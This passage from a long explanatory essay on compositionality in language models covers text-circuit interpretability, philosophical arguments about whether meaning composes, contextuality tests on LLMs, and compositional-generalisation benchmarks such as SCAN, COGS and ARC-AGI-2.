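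The largest difference was in systematicity. One kind of neural model fitted the training stories closely but did no better than guessing on the new combinations. Both versions had the same wiring, so systematicity can't come from the wiring alone and also depends on what the boxes are made of and how they are trained. The neural boxes needed much more tuning to get even these results, and Duneau leaves a fuller comparison to later work.

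Other results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell as more synonyms replaced the original words, but the stories with more replacements were also longer, so the productivity problem may have caused the drop. Duneau also used some stories of the harder kind to choose among trained models, which makes the test less independent than if only training stories had been used. Every model in the comparison was a text circuit, so the experiment does not show whether the wiring helped the models generalise better than an ordinary network would.

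*Mu-DisCoCat* (Abbaszadeh and Moore, 2026) tests new combinations in images as well as words. It uses DisCoCat, not text circuits, to match images with descriptions. The model first learns about single objects, then keeps that knowledge fixed while it learns the relations between them. In simulation, it recognised relations in unfamiliar situations more accurately than CLIP, a neural network that compares images with text.

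### "Is somebody in the park?"

Duneau then examined a quantum model trained for the productivity test to find out why it did worse on longer stories. The analysis compared fragments of diagrams instead of drawing each box. One fragment might represent Andrew going to the park, and another Clara going to the park. Duneau attached one of the possible answers, such as "Andrew is in the park", to both fragments and calculated the overlap between the results. An overlap of 1 means the fragments are interchangeable for that answer, and 0 means they are completely different.

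For questions about whether Andrew is in the park, the main comparisons were:

| Fragments | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park / Andrew does nothing | different | different |
| Andrew goes to the park / Andrew goes to the kitchen | different | different |
| Andrew goes to the park / Clara goes to the park | different | similar for the answer "yes", different for "no" |
| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen / the same places in reverse | different | fairly similar |
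| Andrew reaches the park before Clara / after Clara | the same | different |
| Andrew goes to the park / Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | the same | overlap of about 0.5 |

The model handled the simplest cases almost perfectly. It was also correct about a person who had done nothing, which never occurred in its data. Sentences about people picking things up mostly didn't affect its answers, although "put down" sometimes interfered with them.

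In the third row, the overlap of a story with "Andrew is in the park" stayed much the same when Clara went there instead. This suggested that the model confused Andrew with Clara but did not prove it, because the model chooses the answer with the larger overlap, and the overlap with "no" did change. So Duneau went back to complete stories and sorted them by how many sentences mentioned the place in the question. When someone else was there, the model was usually wrong, and its most common mistake was to answer "yes", so it was answering something closer to "Is somebody in the park?"

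This also explains the drop in accuracy on longer stories. Suppose each other person is equally likely to be in any of eight places. With one other person, the chance that somebody else is in the park is 12.5%. With seven, it is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61%. The two questions therefore usually have the same answer in a short story, and a model can score well without learning the difference between them. Duneau suspects that a bias in the shorter stories also explains why introducing the easiest ones first made the model fit the training data too closely.

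"Somebody" is only an approximate description. The model also had trouble with the order in which Andrew visited places, as the fourth row shows. Duneau finds this unsurprising because most boxes were reversible quantum operations, which cannot simply erase where someone was before.

### Known wiring, unknown boxes

The circuit for a story can be drawn, and every box in it named, before training. But researchers had to analyse the trained models, as in post-hoc interpretability, to discover that "turns around" was 6° off and that a test labelled "Andrew is in the park" responded to Clara. In the talk slides *Compositionality in NLP*, Duneau describes the result of taking such a model apart as "many labelled black boxes".

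The labels in a text circuit can be wrong. The bAbI model is compositionally interpretable by Tull and colleagues' definition because all its wires and boxes have names, but a reader who trusted those names would have misunderstood what it computes. The label would have failed the stricter condition of Gauderis and colleagues, which requires an explanation to match the calculation as well as the diagram.

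The analysis was still easier than it would have been with an ordinary network, where researchers such as Arora and colleagues first have to find the relevant neurons. In a text circuit, the box for "follows" is the calculation the model performs whenever "follows" appears in the text, so the analyst can immediately check whether it does what following should do.

Duneau distinguishes a model built from parts from one that only behaves as if it were. A table listing every possible story with its answer could behave exactly like a perfect text circuit. An explanation in terms of walking and following would predict the table's answers but would not describe how it produced them. Duneau therefore limits this kind of explanation to models that actually compute their answers by combining the parts.

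Because every story uses the same boxes, a finding about one box also applies to untested stories. We can predict from the 6° error that the model will have trouble with anyone who turns around many times in a row, whether the story has three people or thirty. Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction about a weight-sparse transformer, but they first had to find the circuit.

No-influence arguments also narrow down the possible sources of a mistake. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer about whether Andrew is in the park. If Andrew went to the office and Clara to the kitchen, the diagram rules out the sentence about Clara as a cause. If Clara went to the park instead, that sentence could have caused the mistake, and an experiment would be needed to show whether it did.

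Some of the evidence didn't require access to the circuit. An ordinary test could have found the "somebody" problem by sorting the model's mistakes by how many people were in the park. Working with fragments also lets researchers test incomplete stories and measure how far an answer's overlap has moved, even if the final answer stays the same.

An analyst still has to decide which fragments to compare. Someone who had tried different places but never swapped Andrew for Clara would have missed the main fault. Duneau tested a small set of cases suggested by common sense, in a world of eight people, eight places and four objects. A larger vocabulary would allow many more confusions, and common sense may not suggest all of them. Drawing the boxes on a globe gives a deeper understanding but becomes impractical for boxes that act on more than about two qubits. Comparing fragments still works for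 larger boxes.

Knowing the parts also makes it easier to see what to repair. In the walking model, a designer could require that turning around twice does nothing, which would remove the 6° error for stories of any length. For the bAbI model, Duneau suggests adding more spare qubits, or giving each noun an extra qubit that the circuit eventually discards. Either change would allow the boxes to discard the information that Andrew was once in the park, but they would still have to learn to do so in training.

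## Is natural language compositional, and is grammar the right structure?

Correcting the box for a word improves the circuit for every text that uses the word, if the word contributes the same thing to each text. Grammar-based models are built on the assumptions that words do this and that their contributions combine according to grammar. Inspecting a trained circuit can't show whether these assumptions are true, because they are about language.

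### Why people expect meaning to compose

The usual argument for compositionality is that people can understand new sentences. This ability doesn't extend to new words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who has never met "lugubrious" needs to have it explained, because the word has no familiar parts.

A related argument is that people who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can also understand "the dog is awake". The pattern doesn't always hold, though. The philosopher Kent Johnson doubts that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" thereby understands "within a watch". The argument works only if words fall into classes whose members can always replace one another.

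Neither argument shows that meaning always composes. People might work out new sentences by a procedure that uses more than the meanings of the parts, such as which synonym is used. They could also have a general ability to understand new sentences even if the meanings of some sentences didn't compose. Jerry Fodor, who with Zenon Pylyshyn made the second argument famous, held that thought is compositional but natural languages are not. In *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, Krempel (2019) objects that this view conflicts with Fodor's own arguments.

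### Idioms, compounds and cranes

Idioms are the most obvious exceptions. "Pull strings" means to use one's influence, which has nothing to do with string. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies part of the idiom's meaning. A dictionary that listed "pull strings" as one long word would not account for this. Some linguists, known as construction grammarians, think that half-fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted" are everywhere. If they are right, freely composed phrases may be the exception.

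Noun compounds are difficult because grammar joins the two nouns without specifying how they are related. For example, "book thief" means someone who steals books, but "cat burglar" doesn't mean someone who steals cats.

The meaning of other words depends on the words around them. Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Understanding the Semantic Space*, ask how people understand "small" when it describes a mosquito, a church or a planet. Compositional semantics can handle this case by treating "small" as a function that takes a noun's meaning as input, as DisCoCat already does with adjectives.

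"I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" is a harder case. Readers choose the machine over the bird because they know a bird can't lift a steel beam. The usual reply is that the sentence has two meanings, that each composes normally, and that choosing between them is a separate job. A density matrix can keep both senses available, but the model still needs some knowledge of the world to choose.

### What Mary believes about grass

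Belief reports cause a deeper problem, which Duneau illustrates with Mary, who believes that grass is green. Suppose that "is green" and "reflects light of about 550 nanometres" have the same meaning because they apply to exactly the same things. In a compositional model, replacing one phrase with the other can't change a sentence's meaning, so "Mary believes that grass is green" must mean the same as "Mary believes that grass reflects light of about 550 nanometres". But if Mary knows nothing about wavelengths, the first report is true and the second is false.

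The model fails because "believes" receives only the meaning of the clause, without any record of the words that produced it. A weaker principle, called global compositionality, would let "believes" depend on how the clause was built. Since "green" is a single word and the description of wavelengths is a phrase, the two reports could then differ in meaning. The principle wouldn't help with two single words that have the same meaning. Duneau's circuits also can't use it, because the meaning of a larger expression there can depend only on the meanings of its immediate parts.

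### How to make any language compositional

Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proves that a theorist can always get around such cases. Let m assign any meanings whatsoever to a set of expressions. Then there is another assignment μ for which

μ(s t) = μ(s)(μ(t))  and  μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation makes μ compositional, because applying the meaning of s to the meaning of t gives the meaning of the two together. The second lets us recover the original meanings from the new ones.

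The trick is to turn each meaning into a lookup table. In Zadrozny's example, the table for "high" contains:

- its ordinary meaning, for when it stands alone
- the meaning of "high wall", for when the next word is "wall"
- the meaning of "high seas", for when the next word is "seas"

Looking up "seas" in the table correctly gives the open sea, and each further noun needs its own line. In mathematics, any table like this counts as a function, however arbitrary its entries. The same method could even assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet so that the meaning of every sentence was a function of the meanings of its letters.

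The principle of compositionality therefore excludes nothing by itself, much as the term "compositional model" excludes nothing if any network can be drawn as a diagram. Calling a language or a model compositional is informative only once someone has specified which meanings and which ways of combining them are allowed.

### Replies that restrict the parts

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replies that the theorem avoids the problem instead of solving it. Meanings fail to compose when two expressions with the same meaning give different results in the same position, as in Mary's case. Zadrozny's tables give the two expressions different meanings only to remove this conflict. If this were allowed, it would be simpler to define each expression's new meaning as the expression itself paired with its old meaning. No two expressions would then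 share a meaning, so no conflict could arise, and we would have learned nothing about language.

Changing the meanings is more reasonable when there is an independent motive. In an example from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof that Westerståhl discusses, "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but "He whistles" makes sense only after the first. If a sentence's meaning includes the people it introduces, the two sentences differ in meaning and the text is compositional again. Text circuits make a similar change by representing the man with a wire.

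Lappin and Zadrozny reply in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that the theorem's new meanings are less arbitrary than they look. A version of the construction gives the same meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere, and any compositional account has to give different meanings to those that aren't. They say the critics have added a requirement that expressions which seem to mean the same receive the same value. This is fair, but it also confirms that the principle gets its content from such requirements.

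Zadrozny proposes restricting how meanings may combine, and illustrates this with numerals. If a grammar builds 347 by writing 7 to the right of 34, the value is 10 × 34 + 7, and the same formula works for every numeral. If the grammar instead writes 3 to the left of 47, the value is 100 × 3 + 47, but replacing 47 with 475 changes the multiplier to 1,000. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts works for all numerals built this way.

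No function of the two values can work, because this grammar allows leading zeros. The numerals 5 and 05 have the same value, but putting a 3 in front of them gives 35 and 305. This is the same kind of conflict as in Mary's case. It disappears if a numeral's meaning includes its length as well as its value, which is a much smaller change than listing every numeral in a table. Whether meanings compose depends on which grammar we choose and what we count as meaning.

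In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny suggests preferring the shortest description. Ten verbs and 100 nouns make 1,000 two-word sentences. All have regular meanings except "kick bucket", which means to die. Zadrozny compares three ways to describe them:

| Description | Approximate length in symbols |
|---|---|
| lookup tables that make the meanings compositional | 30,000 |
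| list of every sentence with its meaning | 18,000 |
| general rule with a few extra lines for "kick" and "bucket" | under 300 |

On this view, the lookup tables satisfy the principle but are a poor account of the language. Compositionality also becomes a matter of degree, since each idiom adds to the length.

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) applies a similar idea to representations in general, including those of images. A representation is more compositional if describing it as a function of parts compresses it more. Like *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), the paper uses Kolmogorov complexity as its measure, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. No general procedure can calculate this length, so researchers have to estimate it.

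### What the designers of text circuits concede

Duneau accepts that English is "most likely, not quite compositional", meaning that no grammar with all the properties we would want makes English compositional. The circuits cover a fragment of English without idioms, noun compounds or words whose meanings depend on context.

A designer could enlarge the fragment by adding boxes, such as one for an idiom or one for "green" as Mary understands it, but Duneau notes that this bloats the grammar. With ten people, every word that can occur in a belief would need ten extra versions, and sentences about what Alice thinks Mary believes could need a version for each pair of people. Each version would have fewer examples to learn from. With enough boxes, the grammar becomes Zadrozny's lookup table, and naming the boxes no longer explains much because each one applies to so few texts.

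Alternatively, the wires could carry more information. The meaning of "grass is green" could include several versions of the fact, and the box for "believes" could select the one that suits Mary. This keeps the vocabulary small, but the selection then happens in the learned numbers, so the diagram doesn't show how the version is selected.

Duneau also suggests a compromise for idioms, in which a particular combination of words has an exceptional meaning while those words compose normally elsewhere. The model would then no longer be strictly compositional, and any proof about it would have to allow for the exceptions.

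### A test borrowed from physics

Some researchers think the problem goes beyond exceptions, because words have no fixed meanings to combine. Ordinary dependence on context isn't enough to show this, since a fixed rule can take the context as an input. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) explains that contextuality in quantum physics is a stronger property. Roughly, it means that no set of answers fixed in advance can account for the results of all the measurements.

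The standard test is called CHSH, after the four physicists who devised it. One party answers question A or A′, another answers B or B′, and every answer is 1 or −1. If E(A, B) is the average product of the answers to A and B, then

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′).

Suppose that the four answers a, a′, b and b′ are fixed before anyone asks. Each round then contributes

a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′).

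One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S must be between −2 and 2. Quantum particles can reach about 2.83.

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 32 language models in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. Separate copies of a model interpreted a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". The four settings were short personas, including a bus driver and someone haunted by past mistakes. A second call to a model classified each interpretation as one of the word's two main meanings, scored as 1 and −1.

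They repeated this with different word pairs, word orders and randomness settings for the model's output. |S| exceeded the limit of 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations (35.6%) and reached 4. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2026) also reports violations in tests of how chatbots combine concepts.

Agostino and colleagues conclude that a language model produces meaning when it interprets a text, instead of retrieving one that was already there. They argue that no assignment of fixed meanings to a network's internal states could reproduce these results, which would limit what researchers can learn by dividing the network into features or circuits. If they are right, a text circuit with one fixed meaning per word could not fully capture such interpretations either.

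### What a sceptic would answer

A sceptic would first ask whether one party's answer depended on the other party's question. Suppose that both parties always answer 1, except that the second answers −1 to B′ when the first has question A:

| Questions | First answer | Second answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B′ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A′ and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A′ and B′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

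S is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, although both parties follow a simple fixed rule. *Quantum nonclassicality as a marginal problem* (2026) notes that one bit of information about the context is enough for an ordinary system to exceed the limit. Physicists can prevent this by keeping the particles too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, but words in a sentence constantly influence one another.

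*A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, warned that direct influences might explain values above 2. Agostino and colleagues report no check for this in the newer experiment. Values near 4 also exceed what quantum physics allows. Agostino and colleagues say these values occur mainly in smaller models and may reflect overfitting.

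Because the separate copies shared no information, their answers should keep S within the limit, apart from chance. With only ten trials per combination, chance has a large effect. Suppose the answer to A is a coin toss and the other three answers are always 1, so that the true value of S is exactly 2. If each of the four averages came from its own ten trials, the estimate of S would exceed 2 about 41% of the time. If the averages instead came from the same four answers in each trial, the estimate could never exceed 2. The reported violations therefore need a better explanation before they can support a conclusion about meaning.

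Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, allowed for direct influences and found no contextuality in any of the data they reviewed, including data on word combinations. Later, Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues, in *On the Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases*, found that it was possible in ambiguous phrases, and *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017) presents evidence of it from an experiment on human choices. But Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, could explain the data from another series of such experiments by direct influences alone. They doubt that any psychological data could settle the matter.

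Even a genuine violation would not prevent researchers from analyzing a language model's parts, because the model runs on an ordinary computer and its parameters are the same for every prompt. A violation could show that "bank" has no single meaning that holds in all contexts, but researchers who study transformers don't need such a meaning. They can look for features that activate on "bank" in some sentences and not in others.

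### Structure without a grammar

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, also use category theory but do not assume a grammar. Language models learn to continue texts grammatically without being given grammatical rules. Bradley and colleagues take this to suggest that the probabilities of different continuations already contain all the important grammatical information.

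In their category, the objects are expressions, and the arrow from x to y carries a number π(y|x), the probability that y extends x. They give these illustrative values:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | red firetruck | 0.02 |
| red | red idea | 0.00001 |
| red | blue sky | 0 |

The last value is 0 because "blue sky" doesn't contain "red". When one arrow follows another, their numbers are multiplied. If "red firetruck" extends to "red firetruck for sale" with probability 0.1, then "red" extends to "red firetruck for sale" with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. A category whose arrows carry this kind of extra information is called an enriched category.

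The meaning of an expression x is its pattern of extensions, the function that assigns π(c|x) to every text c. This extends the idea behind word vectors from neighbouring words to whole texts. The patterns also support operations that resemble "and", "or" and "if". In a simplified version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". The implication fails in the context of "ruby" because some texts contain "ruby" and "red" but not "blue".

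Bradley and colleagues describe their approach as roughly the reverse of DisCoCat. DisCoCat builds the meaning of a text from its words, while they derive the meaning of a short expression from the longer texts that contain it. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since the meanings of words and sentences could determine each other.

Idioms and belief reports cause no difficulty here, since "high seas" has its own pattern of extensions and so does each report about Mary, but this success is partly trivial, for the reason Westerståhl gave. An expression assigns positive probabilities only to texts that contain it, so no two expressions can have exactly the same pattern. Even "car" and "automobile" have different meanings, and calling them nearly synonymous requires a further way to compare their patterns.

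The theory also doesn't explain how any particular network calculates the probabilities, so it is an alternative to DisCoCat as an account of language but not as a way to build an interpretable model. It does weaken the case for choosing a grammar in advance, because it shows how one could define structure from the texts themselves.

### Texts that suit a grammar-based model

A grammar-based model works best when words keep the same meaning throughout a text and the grammar shows how they relate. It also works better on questions that need no background knowledge, such as Duneau's questions about who is in which place. An open-ended question may have no answer that can be composed from the text.

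Formal languages fit this description well, because their designers can choose the grammar and the meanings together. Logical puzzles are also good candidates if they state all the relevant facts. Duneau adds legal documents, and names poetry and reported speech as areas where English tends to be less compositional. In the reported speech "Over the years, John told me that he left two days ago", for example, "two days ago" refers to a different date each time John says it, so replacing it with one particular date changes the meaning.

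Legal documents are a mixed case. A contract that defines "the Supplier" and "the Goods" on its first page removes much of the ambiguity, and a circuit could track who must deliver what to whom. But a contract may also require "reasonable" care, which depends on circumstances that the text doesn't describe. Many legal questions also depend on what someone knew or believed, which raises the problem of Mary and the grass again.

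## Do ordinary networks learn to compose without being built to?

Where language is compositional, an ordinary network might learn how to combine the parts from examples alone. If it did, supporters of grammar-based models could no longer argue that these models handle new combinations better, and would have to rely on interpretability.

### A phrase book or a grammar

The classic argument that ordinary networks can't learn to compose comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which contrasts learning a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a real speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and explain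 it by saying that the two sentences, and the thoughts behind them, are made of the same parts.

A network does not have to reuse parts in this way. It could have one unit for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved, and these units could be no more closely related to each other than to a unit for having a handle. Training could then teach the network to represent John in either role without the other.

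Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbolic system, just as a computer chip can. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for networks as a theory of the mind: they are inadequate if they can't explain systematicity, and they are not an alternative to symbolic systems if they explain it by running one.

An engineer would be happy with a network that learned to run a symbolic system. But the argument also suggests teaching a network some combinations and testing whether it can handle the others.

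### Tests that networks failed

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, learn to compose. In their SCAN test, the network has to translate 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk".

| What is new in the test | Accuracy |
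|---|---|
| a random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "jump" in combinations, after training on "jump" alone and other verbs in combinations | 12.5% |

The first two figures are for the best network on each test, and the third comes from *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). A network could learn "run twice", "walk twice" and "jump" but still fail at "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni told the best network how many actions to produce, it still reached only 60.2% on long commands, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain those failures.

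*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) required networks to translate sentences closer to ordinary English into logical formulas. In training, "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The test included sentences with it as the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but only 16–35% on sentences that required new combinations.

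SCAN and COGS both had flaws. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed SCAN, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands, and found that models that did well on the original didn't necessarily do well on the reverse. COGS, by contrast, was harder than it needed to be. Its formulas number things by their position in the sentence, so a network that understood a sentence could still be marked wrong for writing the wrong number. *ReCOGS* (2023) changed such details without changing any meanings. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) report that the same kinds of network then did much better on new sentence structures.

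In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models on multi-step problems, such as multiplying long numbers. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) summarises their result as showing that transformers repeat memorised pieces of calculations and fail badly when a problem needs more steps than they have seen.

### Teaching the skill of combining

Also in 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that a transformer can do much better with different training. Their method, meta-learning, gives the network many small tasks in which the same words mean different things each time. Memorising the meanings doesn't help, so the network has to learn how to combine whatever meanings it is given.

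*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that meta-learning methods bring transformers above 70% on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS. Other methods get nearly perfect scores, but they need extra training data or special architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that scores 99.59% on SCAN without training on it, but someone has to supply SCAN's grammar.

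The meta-learning result counts against the view that networks need built-in symbols to compose. But the researchers designed the training to teach this skill, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn it from ordinary text.

SLOG, a successor to COGS with harder sentence structures, shows that built-in rules have gaps too. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compares a parser that combines meanings by hand-written rules, a new system that learns its rules, and two general language models, T5 and LLaMA:

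| | Hand-written rules | Learned rules | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 kinds of structure | 70.8% | 67.3% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep in the middle of a sentence | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions like "What did a mouse award to a girl?" | 29.4% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.6% |
| Relative clauses about an indirect object | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |

The language models' scores date from 2023, so they don't describe current models. The hand-written rules score 0% in the last row because they can't express that structure, so training wouldn't help. Wei's system learns its rules from data, but every word in that data was labelled with a grammatical type, so the system isn't evidence that an ordinary network would find the rules unaided.

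### What current models can do

Current models are much better than earlier ones at applying unfamiliar rules. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how to turn the first grid of each pair into the second, and does the same to a new grid. Many puzzles combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

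That rise makes it hard to argue that networks can't combine rules in new ways, but it is less clear how new the combinations were. Vegner and colleagues note that the original ARC had no systematic description of how its puzzles were built, and that outsiders don't know what large models were trained on. The score also counts only finished grids, so it can't show how a model arrived at them.

A controlled test requires researchers to train their own model. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or finding the most common one. They held back some sequences for testing. Models that gave only the final result often did well on these new sequences, but mainly because different sequences can have the same effect. "Sort the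 letters, then find the most common one" gives the same result as "find the most common letter, then sort", so a model trained on one has already learned the answers to the other.

Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent like this in the training data, and 4% when none did. Such equivalents don't arise with operations that replace each letter by another according to a random table, and there accuracy was 0%, even for sequences of two operations.

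Models that wrote down the result of each operation were nearly perfect on the same sequences. Writing down each result lets the network handle an unfamiliar sequence as a series of familiar single steps. These models still did worse when the sequences were much longer or shorter than in training, or when an operation appeared in an unusual position.

Larger models show the same pattern. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and that Boyne was born in 1971, but get the answer wrong when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often models fail such questions when they get both steps right separately:

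| Model | Failures |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 31% |

The models had to infer the task from ten examples, so some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the question. All of the models are now old, but newer experiments show the same weakness. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models were given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of those others was born. They could not reliably beat guessing.

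Combining many parts can also be harder than the difficulty of each part would suggest. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed 97% of web tasks made from three familiar parts and 46% of those made from eight. If each part failed independently at the same rate, 97% on three parts would imply about 92% on eight, so most of the drop must come from combining the parts.

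A program outside the network can do some of this work. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to write code that divides a long task into pieces, sends each piece to a language model and combines the answers. For example, the code counts the questions of a certain type in a long list by sending out short batches for labelling and adding up the labels. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, and it improved more on them than the same network did when it read the whole input itself.

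This arrangement happens to resemble a text circuit. The code is a readable record of how the pieces fit together, and each call to the language model is a box whose contents nobody has explained.

### Inside a two-step answer

A correct answer doesn't show that the network composed it. Arora and colleagues' experiments suggest that Llama does identify Texas as the state Dallas is in before it names Austin. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for such intermediate steps in a smaller Llama model on a wider range of tasks. They used the logit lens, which shows which words the network would rank highest if it produced its answer after a given layer.

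In one task, the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. For "bogus", the lens should show "authentic" and then "auténtico", and the English opposite did usually appear first. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director. Most answers clearly either went through an intermediate step or did not, and whether a task's answers did so had little to do with their accuracy.

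The direct route was more common in tasks where roughly the same shift in the network's vector space leads from every question to its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a network treats a relation as a single step if it represents that relation well, and composes the rest. If so, the training data affects which steps the network computes separately, and a person who divides the task in the obvious way may be looking for a step the network doesn't compute.

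The lens can miss information that the network stores in another form. But a second tool gave similar results, and so did experiments that altered the network's internal states.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain one way composition fails. They trained a transformer on single facts about an invented world and on some two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions only if the second fact had appeared as a second step in training. It eventually answered these perfectly if the first fact also came from the set used to build the training questions; otherwise it improved only partly. It failed on all other new two-step questions, although it knew both facts.

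For example, if training includes a question about the capital of the state containing Houston, the network can learn to answer the same question about Dallas, because it has practised going from Texas to Austin as a second step. If it has learned that Columbus is the capital of Ohio only as a single fact, and never used it as a second step, it can't answer the question about Cleveland.

The network's lower layers identify the state, and its upper layers should then look up the capital. But when the network learned the single fact about Ohio, the lower layers did the lookup, and the upper layers learned only to pass on the result. The fact is therefore stored too early in the network to be used in a second step. The researchers fixed this by making the lower and upper layers share parameters and running them twice, so that whatever looks up the first fact can also look up the second. This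 builds a small amount of structure into the network, though nothing like a grammar.

Montague's condition is that combining expressions should correspond to combining their meanings. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that the more closely a network's internal representations satisfy this condition, the better the network generalises to new combinations.

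### Same answers, different parts

Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, whereas most tests measure behaviour. They describe an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. The model became excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

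In that case a harder behavioural test exposed the problem. But even perfect behaviour wouldn't show what a network's parts are. A network could calculate 3 × (4 + 5) by adding first, to get 3 × 9, or by multiplying first, to get 12 + 15. Both methods are compositional and give the same answer for all numbers. An analyst who looked for the sum 9 in a network that multiplies first wouldn't find it.

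Duneau makes the distinction precise. Suppose that e turns a story s into a diagram, and g calculates a value for any diagram. A model M has a compositional structure if it calculates its answers as

M(s) = g(e(s)).

Because g works on any diagram, it also gives a fragment such as "to the park" a value that an analyst can examine separately. A model counts as merely behaving compositionally if some suitable g would reproduce its answers, but Duneau notes that finding this g may be very difficult. Typing "to the park" into a chatbot doesn't reveal the phrase's value, because the reply is the model's response to a very short text, not what the phrase contributes to a longer one.

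Separate parts don't guarantee good behaviour either, as Duneau's own circuit showed when it confused Andrew with Clara.

The success of ordinary networks therefore weakens the argument that models need built-in structure to handle new combinations, but it barely affects the argument about inspection. Researchers could find the 6° error in the walking model because they knew which component to examine. A chatbot that answered the same questions correctly might have a similar fault, but researchers would first have to find out whether anything in it corresponds to "turns around".

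## What built-in composition costs in capability

A chatbot can both answer questions about a story and write one, and no grammar-based model comes close to that. Some of this gap follows from the design of grammar-based models, but the rest may only reflect how few people have worked on them and with how little computing power.

### Tensors with billions of numbers

In DisCoCat, a word's tensor has one index for each basic type in its grammatical type, so tensors quickly become very large. If noun and sentence vectors both have 300 numbers, an adjective needs 300², or 90,000. A transitive verb needs 300³, or 27 million, and a verb with two objects, such as "give", needs 300⁴, or 8.1 billion, as *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* points out. An adverb that modifies a verb phrase also has four indices, so fifty such adverbs would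 contain as many numbers as Llama 3.1 405B has parameters.

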